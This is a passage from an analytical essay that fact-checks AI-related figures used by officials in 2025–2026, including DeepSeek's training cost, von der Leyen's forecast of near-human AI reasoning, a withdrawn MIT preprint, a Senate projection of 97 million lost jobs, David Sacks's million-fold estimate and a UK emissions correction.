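Eight days after the hearing, another committee, the House Select Committee on China, published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which did not use the $5.6 million figure. It cited $420 million in initial funding and SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. These numbers fit the committee's argument that DeepSeek was a well-funded threat that depended on American technology, and the committee recommended tighter export controls. They also give a better idea of the company's resources than $5.6 million does, although neither is the cost of developing a model.

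The House Select Committee on China misstated the chip figure when it announced its report. According to the announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". In the report, 60,000 is the number of chips the company was thought to have. India's ministry had made the opposite error, describing the chips used for one run as everything DeepSeek owned. Both offices were shortening a longer text, and a writer who doesn't know that a company trains a model on only some of its chips can easily confuse "has" with "used".

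Journalists also misread the figure. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* compared the committee's findings with the $6 million, which it correctly described as the cost of a final training run. But it attributed that run to R1 and treated the figure as excluding the much larger "foundational training". The figure is almost entirely the cost of that foundational training, which produced V3.

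The committee eventually used DeepSeek's number, though in hours instead of dollars. In January 2026, its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about help that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek. The letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes a boast in Nvidia's internal records that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". DeepSeek multiplied those hours by $2 to get $5.576 million. It had already published the same sentence, word for word, in the abstract of its December 2024 report.

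Moolenaar added that this was less than American developers typically need for a leading model. The comparison is fair if it is between final training runs, and V3 did use about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3. But the letter repeats DeepSeek's misleading phrase "full training" without noting that the figure excludes earlier research. A reader could therefore still mistake the final run for the whole development effort, thirteen months after DeepSeek published its report.

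All the confirmed official uses of the figure are from India or the United States. Newspapers around the world printed it, so other parliaments and international bodies may well have repeated it. The list is short probably because of where people have looked.

### What each argument needed

Vaishnaw wanted to defend a modest budget, Trump hoped for cheaper AI, and some people in Washington wondered whether export controls were working. The cost of V3's final training run is weak evidence on all three points because each depends heavily on costs the figure excludes.

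For India, those were the costs of acquiring a capable research team and enough hardware for its experiments. DeepSeek had published its methods and released its models for anyone to use, so a follower could avoid repeating some of its failed experiments. That is a reason to expect the next model like V3 to cost less than the original, but $5.5 million was still not the cost of the original.

Trump's hope was about American companies' total spending. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If those runs had cost a tenth as much and nothing else had changed, OpenAI would have saved less than 9% of that spending. Techniques that make a final run cheaper probably make many experiments cheaper too, so the saving could be larger. But a company may well spend the savings on more experiments.

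R1's price was better evidence of falling costs for people who only wanted to use AI. In the post that Fortune quoted, Baker argued that the $6 million was not the important number and that R1 was 93% cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. A company can set its prices below its own costs, but the price is what customers pay.

The export-control debate was the most complicated, because V3's efficiency could support opposite conclusions. Some commentators took V3 as proof that the controls had failed to restrain China and that developers didn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Allen saw some merit in the first claim but rejected the second. At the hearing, he pointed out that the H800 could legally be sold to China for about a year, until the US government tightened its rules in October 2023. DeepSeek bought many of them in that time. By this account, V3 showed the effects of a badly designed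 rule and was not evidence of how well a stricter one would work.

In his letter, Moolenaar used the low number of chip-hours to argue for stricter enforcement. If Chinese engineers can get near-leading performance from weakened chips, every better chip that reaches them is worth more. Opponents of the controls can reply that limiting chips does less to hold back a country that needs fewer of them. Which side is right depends largely on whether DeepSeek could have done much more with additional chips, and that can't be determined from the cost of one run. The best evidence in the hearing was a 2024 interview that Allen cited, in which DeepSeek's chief executive named American export controls as his company's biggest problem, ahead of money or talent.

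## 2025–2026: The European Commission President's claim that AI would approach human reasoning within a year

At the EU's annual budget conference on May 20, 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that at the time of the last budget negotiations, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this "already next year". She gave no source for either date.

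Documents released on request later showed that the Commission had relied partly on the heads of three American technology companies. Scientists asked the President to withdraw the statement, and she doesn't appear to have done so. AI improved so quickly in 2026 that her forecast now looks much more accurate than her evidence gave reason to expect.

### An argument for a flexible budget

The EU plans most of its spending seven years at a time. The current budget runs from 2021 to 2027 and is worth about €1.2 trillion. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) complained that 90% of it had been allocated from the start and that less than 4% was flexible, which would be under €50 billion. She wanted the next budget to leave more room for surprises. Her examples of things planners can't foresee included AI and natural disasters.

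The dates illustrated von der Leyen's point vividly, since a forecast that moves by 24 years in about five is a good reason not to fix spending in advance. But her argument depended only on forecasts being unreliable, and didn't require AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. That date even fits the argument poorly, because the next budget doesn't start until 2028. It was also odd for her to name a year and then say, in the next sentence, that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

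The Commission President could have made the same case by citing the published 13-year shift in AI researchers' central estimate between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### What the document request turned up

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*. It attributed the claim to the professional knowledge of its staff and to the scientific literature, and named four experts. One was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The other three were the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

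The four men's best-known forecasts from before the speech don't show a shared expectation for 2026. Amodei came closest. He wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields "could come as early as 2026", but could also take much longer. In February 2025, he called 2026 or 2027 possible and 2030 almost certain. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. Huang said in March 2024 that within five years, or by 2029, AI would do well on any test people take. Bengio estimated in 2023 that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away.

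These forecasts concern different things, most of them harder to achieve than "approaching human reasoning". An official could reasonably have concluded from them that something close to human reasoning might arrive within a few years, perhaps even in 2026, but "we expect" is a much stronger claim. If the Commission took its date from Amodei, it treated the early end of his range as the expected year.

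The scientific literature gave even less support for 2026. Bengio chaired the most authoritative review available, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, and the EU nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report's contributors disagreed about how fast AI would progress in the coming months and years, and considered everything from slow to extremely rapid progress possible.

The reply caused a second dispute. The ICCL found that at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, Shrishak argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document, even if staff have checked the output. A Commission spokesperson answered that the institution had its own GPT tool, that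 staff used AI daily under human oversight, and that it had updated its internal guidelines in May. It is unclear what came of the complaint in 2026.

ChatGPT adds its name to many of the web addresses it gives users, so a link copied from it is easy to recognise. Such a link suggests that somebody used the chatbot to look for sources, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the reply. L'Indipendente accused the EU of using chatbots to write its official communications.

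A Commission official may have looked for sources, and found the four names, only after Shrishak asked for them. In that case, the speechwriters might have used something else or nothing in particular. But a speechwriter could equally have used ChatGPT in May and kept the link.

### The open letter and the Commission's answer

On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. It had 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within a week, it had more than 200. The signatories came from psychology, sociology and ethics as well as computer science.

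The signatories objected mainly to the sources. They called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces the passage. They also worried about the Commission's role as a regulator. It has to enforce rules against AI companies and also buys their products, so its staff need to be able to judge those companies' claims independently. Besides the retraction, they asked the Commission to scrutinise such marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence.

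The concern about regulation is sound, because a company that exaggerates what its next model will do may also exaggerate how safe it is, and the same officials will have to assess both claims. But the signatories named only Amodei, Huang and Altman as the basis for the speech. If L'Indipendente's account of the reply is right, they left out Bengio, who didn't run a company selling AI and had spent two years warning about its dangers. Including him would have made it harder to dismiss the whole list as marketing.

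In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, then argued that the speech was part of a wider problem. They quoted the Commission's *AI Continent* plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also quoted Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who had said, without giving evidence, that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence.

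Shrishak and Birhane's examples of the cost of hype are less convincing. The Commission estimated that its internal chatbot project would cost about €7 million over three years, and it had paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. But a chatbot can be useful to an office for drafting and summarising whether human-level AI arrives in 2026 or 2060. The EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years depends more on expectations about AI, but Shrishak and Birhane didn't show that the plan would have been different if von der Leyen had expected a later date.

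Responding in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission expected AI to reach human level in 2026. The spokesperson said it had meant only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should account for different scenarios.

The Commission clarified what it had meant but did not correct the published speech. The sentence about next year is still there, with nothing to indicate that the Commission no longer stands by its plain meaning. The spokesperson's version would have worked well in the speech itself, because it was true and supported the case for flexibility without needing a date.

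The denial was also easier because others had restated her claim in stronger terms. Von der Leyen had said "approach", but MLex summarized her as claiming that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, made the same change and dated the speech to "last week", although it was six months old. In May, the title of a LessWrong post, *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, had already presented her statement as a prediction of human-level AI.

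The difference matters because "approach" is vague. A system can approach human reasoning for years without reaching it, and there is no test for when the approach begins. One commenter on the LessWrong post found the claim reasonable and thought von der Leyen was only moving towards earlier dates in general, which is roughly how the spokesperson later explained it. But von der Leyen had used the same phrase for 2050, and her comparison works only if the phrase meant the same thing both times.

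### Where 2050 probably came from

The Commission hasn't explained the older date, but it resembles the results of expert surveys. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among all 170 respondents and 2050 among the 29 who came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

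Katja Grace and colleagues began a larger series of surveys in 2016, and that year's survey was the newest of its kind when the EU drew up its current budget. They asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. They defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents were instead asked about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

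| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates aren't simple medians of the answers. Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

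F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

The date in the table is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. F(t) averages the forecasts of people who expect machines to get there soon and people who expect it to take centuries, so the date can be one that few respondents would have chosen.

The average curve is also wide. In the 2023 survey, the probability of high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Answers also varied by group. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74.

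The wording of the question had an even larger effect. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Because the answers depend so much on the wording, "around 2050" is a fair summary of expert opinion only if it comes with the question the experts were asked. None of these surveys asked when AI would "approach human reasoning".

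In March 2025, two months before the speech, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a newer survey that dealt with the technology more directly. About three-quarters of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This shows that "we expect this to happen already next year" didn't represent the field's view, although the result doesn't give a date.

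### How much was a change of source

If the 2050 forecast came from surveys and the "next year" forecast from individuals, von der Leyen was comparing different kinds of sources, and part of the 24-year shift would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

Expert opinion moved by 14 years between the two surveys, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Going from 2047 to 2026 adds another 21 years, mostly because the later date comes from different people and a vaguer question. Some of those 21 years may also reflect real change between late 2023 and May 2025, when AI improved a lot. On these numbers, the change of source and question accounts for up to 60% of the 35-year total.

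Comparing individuals' forecasts at both dates would have shown a smaller change, or none. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that the mean of his forecast for human-level AI was 2028, and in 2023 he still gave an even chance by that year. His forecast would have shown no change between the Commission's planning of the 2021 budget and 2025.

Early dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from well-known individuals were easy to find by the time of the speech. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many of them, including one from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, who thought that one or more companies would *claim* to have built AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027". A company can make that claim before most researchers would agree with it. A speechwriter who read a few forecasts like this could easily conclude that experts now expected AGI in 2026.

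The survey was not necessarily the better guide, since surveys include many researchers who work on other parts of AI and haven't thought much about timelines. Leaders of the top AI companies see unreleased models and know what their next training runs will cost, but they also profit if investors and governments believe them. A careful official would have used both kinds of source and identified each one.

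### What had happened by the end of 2026

In the ordinary sense of the words, AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, and in mathematics it far surpassed most human experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The year's AI-assisted proofs included one of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all open problems.

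AI did less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. This was a large improvement, but the model still fell short on most projects. AI in 2026 therefore didn't meet the surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

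Forecasts for 2025 had been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On simple computer tasks they expected 60%, and the result was 72.6%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

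By October 2026, most forecasts looked too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

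Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, which complicates both sides' arguments about the speech. The signatories were right that executives tend to promise too much, but the executives' forecasts were more accurate than those of groups with less to gain. If the Commission had asked only disinterested forecasters, it would have planned for much slower progress than actually occurred.

Todd's scoring is limited because it covers only 18 months, in which AI happened to speed up, and because benchmarks and revenue are easier to score than "human reasoning". The same groups might rank differently over a decade. Earlier evidence was mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. AI was writing high-school essays by the end of 2022, about four years earlier than the researchers had predicted,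 but it still couldn't fold laundry as well as a person. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both conclusions can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel out over 32 milestones, but language models happened to matter most for 2026.

### A misreading that came close to the truth

The sources known on the day of the speech supported saying that some leading figures thought AI might approach human reasoning within a year or two. They didn't support presenting this as the Commission's expectation, and comparing it with a date from an older survey exaggerated how far opinion had moved. The claim was a misreading, though a fairly mild one because "approach" is a weak term.

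The signatories were overconfident too. In November 2025, before 2026 had begun, they called the claim "unscientific and inaccurate". They could show that it was poorly sourced, but no one could yet know that it was inaccurate. They also contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast about technology can be formally proved, including a forecast of slow progress.

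CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, a summary by a digital policy project, reports the even stronger position that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. By then there was quite a lot of relevant data. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2% to 24% in December 2024 and kept rising. METR had measured AI agents completing increasingly long software tasks. These results were evidence, though they didn't prove that human-level reasoning was a year away, and a sceptic could fairly object that contest problems are unlike most human thinking. The 2023 survey had also given a 10% chance of something far more demanding by 2027.

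The letter's warning about a "speculative bubble" doesn't help readers judge the forecast either, because investors can pay too much for companies whose technology works, as they did with internet companies in the 1990s.

Still, the signatories' request for impartial evidence was reasonable, even if that evidence would have suggested too late a date. An independent adviser could have given von der Leyen the survey's central estimate and told her that it was extremely uncertain and that several company heads expected much faster progress. She could then have told her audience that the head of Anthropic thought AI might outdo Nobel Prize winners as early as 2026. That would have been accurate on May 20, 2025, and her listeners would have known that the prediction came from the head of a company that sells AI.

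## 2025–2026: Unsound figures in speeches and reports from Brussels and Washington

On September 25, 2025, four months after von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning, her research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that "in materials science, AI could drive patent filings up by almost 40%" (Science|Business, 2025). That figure probably came from a discredited study. In Washington that year, Senate staff used a chatbot's ratings to project the loss of nearly 100 million jobs, and President Trump's AI adviser multiplied three growth figures to get a million-fold gain.

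### The study behind the patent figure

Zaharieva probably gave the figure at a forum in the European Parliament. BTA's *AI Must Serve Society, Says EU Commissioner Zaharieva* (2025) reports that she spoke there that day and said that AI depends on good data and human judgement. She was about to launch an EU strategy for AI in science, a field for which the EU had set aside nearly €100 million for 2026 and 2027.

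The likely source is *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a preprint (a paper released before peer review) by a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described an experiment in the research laboratory of a large American company. The laboratory had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials with the properties they wanted, introducing it in three waves from May 2022 and choosing at random which teams went first. Teams still waiting for the tool served as the comparison group, so a difference between the groups could be attributed to the tool.

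According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications, and prototypes containing the new materials rose by 17%. Randomised experiments inside working companies are rare, and Toner-Rodgers presented his as the first causal evidence of how AI affects real research and development. Two well-known MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper.

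Even sound data would have supported a narrower claim than Zaharieva's. The 39% figure was for one tool in one laboratory, while she was talking about materials science as a whole. It also left out the cost of the extra patents. After accounting for input costs, the gain in research efficiency reported in the paper was only 13–15%. The reported gains were also very uneven, with the top tenth of scientists producing 81% more and the bottom third barely benefiting.

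### Why MIT disowned it

Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study* mentions a computer scientist outside MIT who questioned the research. Acemoglu and Autor, both at MIT, took their own doubts about the data to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025.

On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT by then. The university had told him to withdraw the preprint, and when he didn't, it asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted the journal he had submitted it to.

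MIT did not say what the review had found, citing its own policy and student privacy laws. Science|Business reported that materials scientists thought the data looked too good to be true, and that some suspected the author had made up all of it. The public evidence doesn't settle whether that suspicion is right, but it shows that the university where the research was done and two economists who had praised it no longer believed the results.

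Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science" even without formal publication. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that two public bodies had already referred to the study. It links to a March 27, 2025, report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and an April 1 item from the European Central Bank.

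By March, MIT's review was under way, but neither the university nor Acemoglu and Autor had made their doubts public. An official who described the preprint accurately that month was therefore reporting a study that hadn't passed peer review but that the two economists still appeared to support. Zaharieva spoke four months after MIT's announcement, which many news outlets had covered. If the preprint was her source, her statement was a misreading, because the study could no longer support any claim about patents.

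The only safe way to correct the patent figure was to delete it, because no better number seems to have existed. Anthony Cheetham, a materials researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Science|Business that he and a colleague knew of no research that had measured AI's effect on patents in the field. The British panel that used OpenAI's outdated 3.4-month figure for growth in training compute, by contrast, could have replaced it with a newer estimate.

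### The Commission's answer

When Science|Business asked for Zaharieva's source, a Commission spokesperson didn't name it or deny that it was the MIT preprint. The spokesperson cited other research, including "a recent contribution in Nature", as evidence that the effect could be about that large. That contribution was a feature article that didn't mention AI's effect on patents. It quoted several materials scientists who were somewhat sceptical of American technology companies' claims to have sped up the discovery of useful materials.

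The journalists also asked several materials scientists who work with AI, and none could suggest another source for the 40%. Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth thought the preprint was the likely source. The circumstantial evidence is strong, since the number, the field and the unusual measure (patent filings) all match, but the Commission has not confirmed that it used the preprint.

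Zaharieva could have made a good case for AI in materials science without the figure. Margraf said that machine learning had been speeding up the field for 20 years and was changing it for the better. Berend Smit, a chemical engineer at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said that AI had too little experimental data to predict whether many new materials would perform well. That shortage would have been an argument for more measurements, which research ministers can fund.

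Her claim was still on the Commission's website when Science|Business published its article in October 2025.

### How Senate staff arrived at 97 million lost jobs

Eleven days after Zaharieva's speech, the Democratic minority staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), led by the independent senator Bernie Sanders, published their own projection. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) projected that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, well over half of all jobs in the country.

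The staff began with O*NET, a catalogue of occupations that the Labor Department sponsors. It had detailed tasks for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to put each task into one of four groups, depending on what technology could do within ten years:

- no automation
- automation with a human involved
- partial automation
- full automation

The question covered language models and machines of every kind. The staff then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

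As an illustration, take an occupation with a million workers, four core tasks and two supplemental ones. If GPT-4.1 rates three of the core tasks as fully automatable and everything else as not automatable, a weighted average gives

(2 × 3) / (2 × 4 + 2) = 60%

If each percentage point of the score removes one per cent of the jobs, the occupation loses 600,000 workers. The staff's account of their method doesn't give the formula for converting scores into job losses, although the total depends on it. If only half of the automatable work led to job cuts, the same ratings would produce fewer than 50 million lost jobs.

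### Tasks and jobs

The conversion is the weakest step because automating part of a job doesn't necessarily remove the same share of workers. In the projection, 40% of registered nurses, about 1.3 million people, lose their jobs to automation. If software took over nurses' paperwork, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, but it could also treat more patients or give each patient more time. Employment can even rise if automation makes a service cheaper and people buy much more of it, although each unit takes less work.

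The staff attributed more to the chatbot than it had produced. The heading of their main table describes "ChatGPT's prediction" of the occupations with the largest job losses, but by their own account, GPT-4.1 had rated tasks and the staff had converted those ratings into job losses.

The ratings are a language model's predictions for the next ten years, and the account of the method includes no check against work that employers have already automated. Some results look doubtful. The projection has 89% of fast-food workers replaced but only 54% of software developers, although AI has advanced much faster in programming than in handling physical objects. It also puts the number of fast-food jobs replaced at 3,310,372, which is too precise for an estimate based on a rating with four possible values, even if the employment data justify seven digits.

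The staff were open about much of this. They wrote in their summary that "no one knows exactly what will happen", acknowledged ChatGPT's limitations, and called the result one possible future, in which companies automate aggressively. A reader of the full text would know that the number came from a chatbot and was very uncertain.

The staff were less careful with a Goldman Sachs estimate that they cited in support. They wrote that the bank had forecast that the world could lose "300 million full-time jobs to automation" because of AI. In its 2023 article, the bank had written that AI could "expose the equivalent of" that many jobs to automation, and it expected AI to complement most jobs rather than replace them. The staff's quotation begins just after the words they changed. This is a clear misreading, because the bank estimated how much work AI might affect and the staff reported the figure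 as jobs lost.

The staff also cited a finding by OpenAI researchers that future language models could affect more than half of the tasks in 46% of jobs. They correctly reported this finding as an effect on tasks, but, like the Goldman Sachs figure, it is not an estimate of unemployment.

### The wording on the day of release

Sanders's announcement was shorter and less careful than the staff's report. The announcement from his office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, opens with a warning that AI and automation "could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade". That sentence keeps the word "could" but doesn't mention the chatbot. Tech.co's *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade* quotes a statement in which Sanders described the report as "finding" that the technology could replace that many jobs, including those of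 40% of registered nurses and 47% of truck drivers.

The word "finding" suggests that someone measured the labour market. The staff reviewed company filings and investor calls, but the job figure came from the chatbot exercise. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) also used "finds" in its headline, but described the analysis as "ChatGPT-based" near the top of the article.

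AI has improved so much since October 2025 that very large job losses by 2035 are quite possible, but the 97 million figure is still poor evidence for them. Sanders also didn't need the figure to support the policies he proposed, which included a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots and more worker ownership of companies. The report argued for these partly from decades of stagnant pay, and a much smaller disruption would have raised the same questions.

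### Sacks's million-fold gain

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, explained the DeepSeek cost figure well in January 2025, but he was less careful with numbers that year when he discussed the future of AI on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. He expected "the models, the chips, and the data centers" each to become 100 times more powerful in four years, by about the end of Trump's term. He multiplied the three gains and concluded, "You're talking about a million x increase".

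Multiplying the three factors of 100 does give a million, which means growth of about 32-fold a year for four years. But Sacks described his third factor as "the raw compute that's available", which already depends on how good the chips in data centres are. Multiplying by better chips as well counts the same improvement twice. To avoid this, the third factor would have to be the number of chips alone, which would have to grow 100-fold in four years.

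Published growth rates give a much smaller total.

| What grows | Sacks's gain over four years | Published rate | Gain over four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 100× | 3× a year | 81× |
| Computing per dollar of AI chips | 100× | 1.38× a year | 3.6× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 100× | 2.5× a year | 39× |

The first and last rates come from Epoch AI. The middle one follows from the assumption Cottier and colleagues used to calculate how quickly chips lose value. Sacks's figure for algorithms was therefore reasonable, but chips improve far more slowly than he supposed. The last row already includes better chips, so the combined gain is 81 × 39, or about 3,200. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, as SemiAnalysis assumed, the gain is about 10,000. Sacks's own numbers give the same result if chips are counted only once.

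The estimate for growth in chips sold came after his remark, so it is fairer to use Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year. Over four years, that multiplies compute by 256 to 625, and better algorithms raise the total gain to between 21,000 and 51,000 times. These figures are higher than those based on chip sales because they describe individual training runs, whose compute has grown faster than the total supply of chips. A million is still about twenty times the highest of these figures.

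### Why a million times the inputs isn't a million times the ability

Sacks was multiplying inputs, which can be done legitimately. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as reducing the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability. With a 100-fold gain in algorithms, a developer can therefore build the same model with a hundredth of the compute, or keep the compute unchanged and should get a model as good as the old methods would have produced with 100 times more. Researchers call the product of the gains in algorithms and compute "effective compute".

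The model's ability doesn't grow in proportion to effective compute. Under the scaling law for language models, the avoidable error, L − E, shrinks as follows if a developer divides compute C well between parameters and data:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

The original Chinchilla estimates of α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28 give an exponent of about −0.15. A million times more effective compute would then cut the avoidable error to about an eighth, and the 3,200-fold gain would cut it to somewhat less than a third. Sacks's total is about 300 times larger than the one calculated from published rates, but the avoidable error of the resulting models would differ by a factor of only about two and a half.

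Prediction error isn't a direct measure of ability. A modest reduction in error may bring a much larger practical gain, because it can let a model solve problems that every earlier model failed. The best score on FrontierMath rose 47-fold between late 2024 and September 2026, but it can't double again because the test stops at 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling and would give a different multiple for the same models.

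Experiments and users' requests also take up much of the computing in new data centres, so not all of it goes towards improving one model. A hundred times more capacity could let a hundred times as many people use the same model, which would matter a great deal to the economy but wouldn't make the model more capable.

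## How a wrong figure gets corrected in the official record

In April 2026, the British government raised its projection of greenhouse gas emissions from AI computing in the UK by a factor of about 100. This is the only confirmed correction of an official AI projection, and it followed a journalist's questions. Britain, the United States and the European Union all have formal procedures for challenging official figures or finding out where they came from, but none is known to have changed a figure about AI.

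### A hundredfold change in an emissions projection

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the original projection in July 2025, in an annex to its plan for national computing. The department estimated that AI computing in the UK could emit 25,000 to 142,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, less than 0.05% of the country's total.

Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, compared these emissions with the electricity behind them. DSIT's highest estimate assumed 11.2 gigawatts of AI data centres. If they ran at 90% of capacity, they would use

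11.2 million kW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 88 billion kWh a year

DSIT's highest estimate, 0.142 million tonnes, works out to 1.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh for that much electricity. The government's target for the grid is 50 grams by 2030. Even if the grid meets that target, the data centres would emit 4.4 million tonnes a year, 31 times DSIT's estimate, which was meant to reflect pessimistic assumptions about clean power.

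The "hundreds of times" in Carbon Brief's headline applies only if the data centres rely heavily on gas. Data Centre Review's *The Government got data centre emissions wrong* fairly objects that this is a scenario, not a forecast. But the 1.6 grams shows that something was wrong with DSIT's figure regardless of how much gas the data centres use.

DSIT declined to tell Gabbatiss more about its analysis, then deleted the emissions assessment and posted a note saying it was updating the modelling. The new version came out on April 20, 2026, four weeks after Carbon Brief's article. According to the list of changes in DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), emissions could now total 34 million to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9–3.4% of the UK's total.

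The old range covered one year, while the new one covers ten. Dividing the new range by ten gives 3.4 million to 12.3 million tonnes a year, so the minimum is 136 times the old one and the maximum is 87 times the old one. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) rounds the difference to 100 times. The gap for 2035 may be smaller, since DSIT expects emissions to be falling by then.

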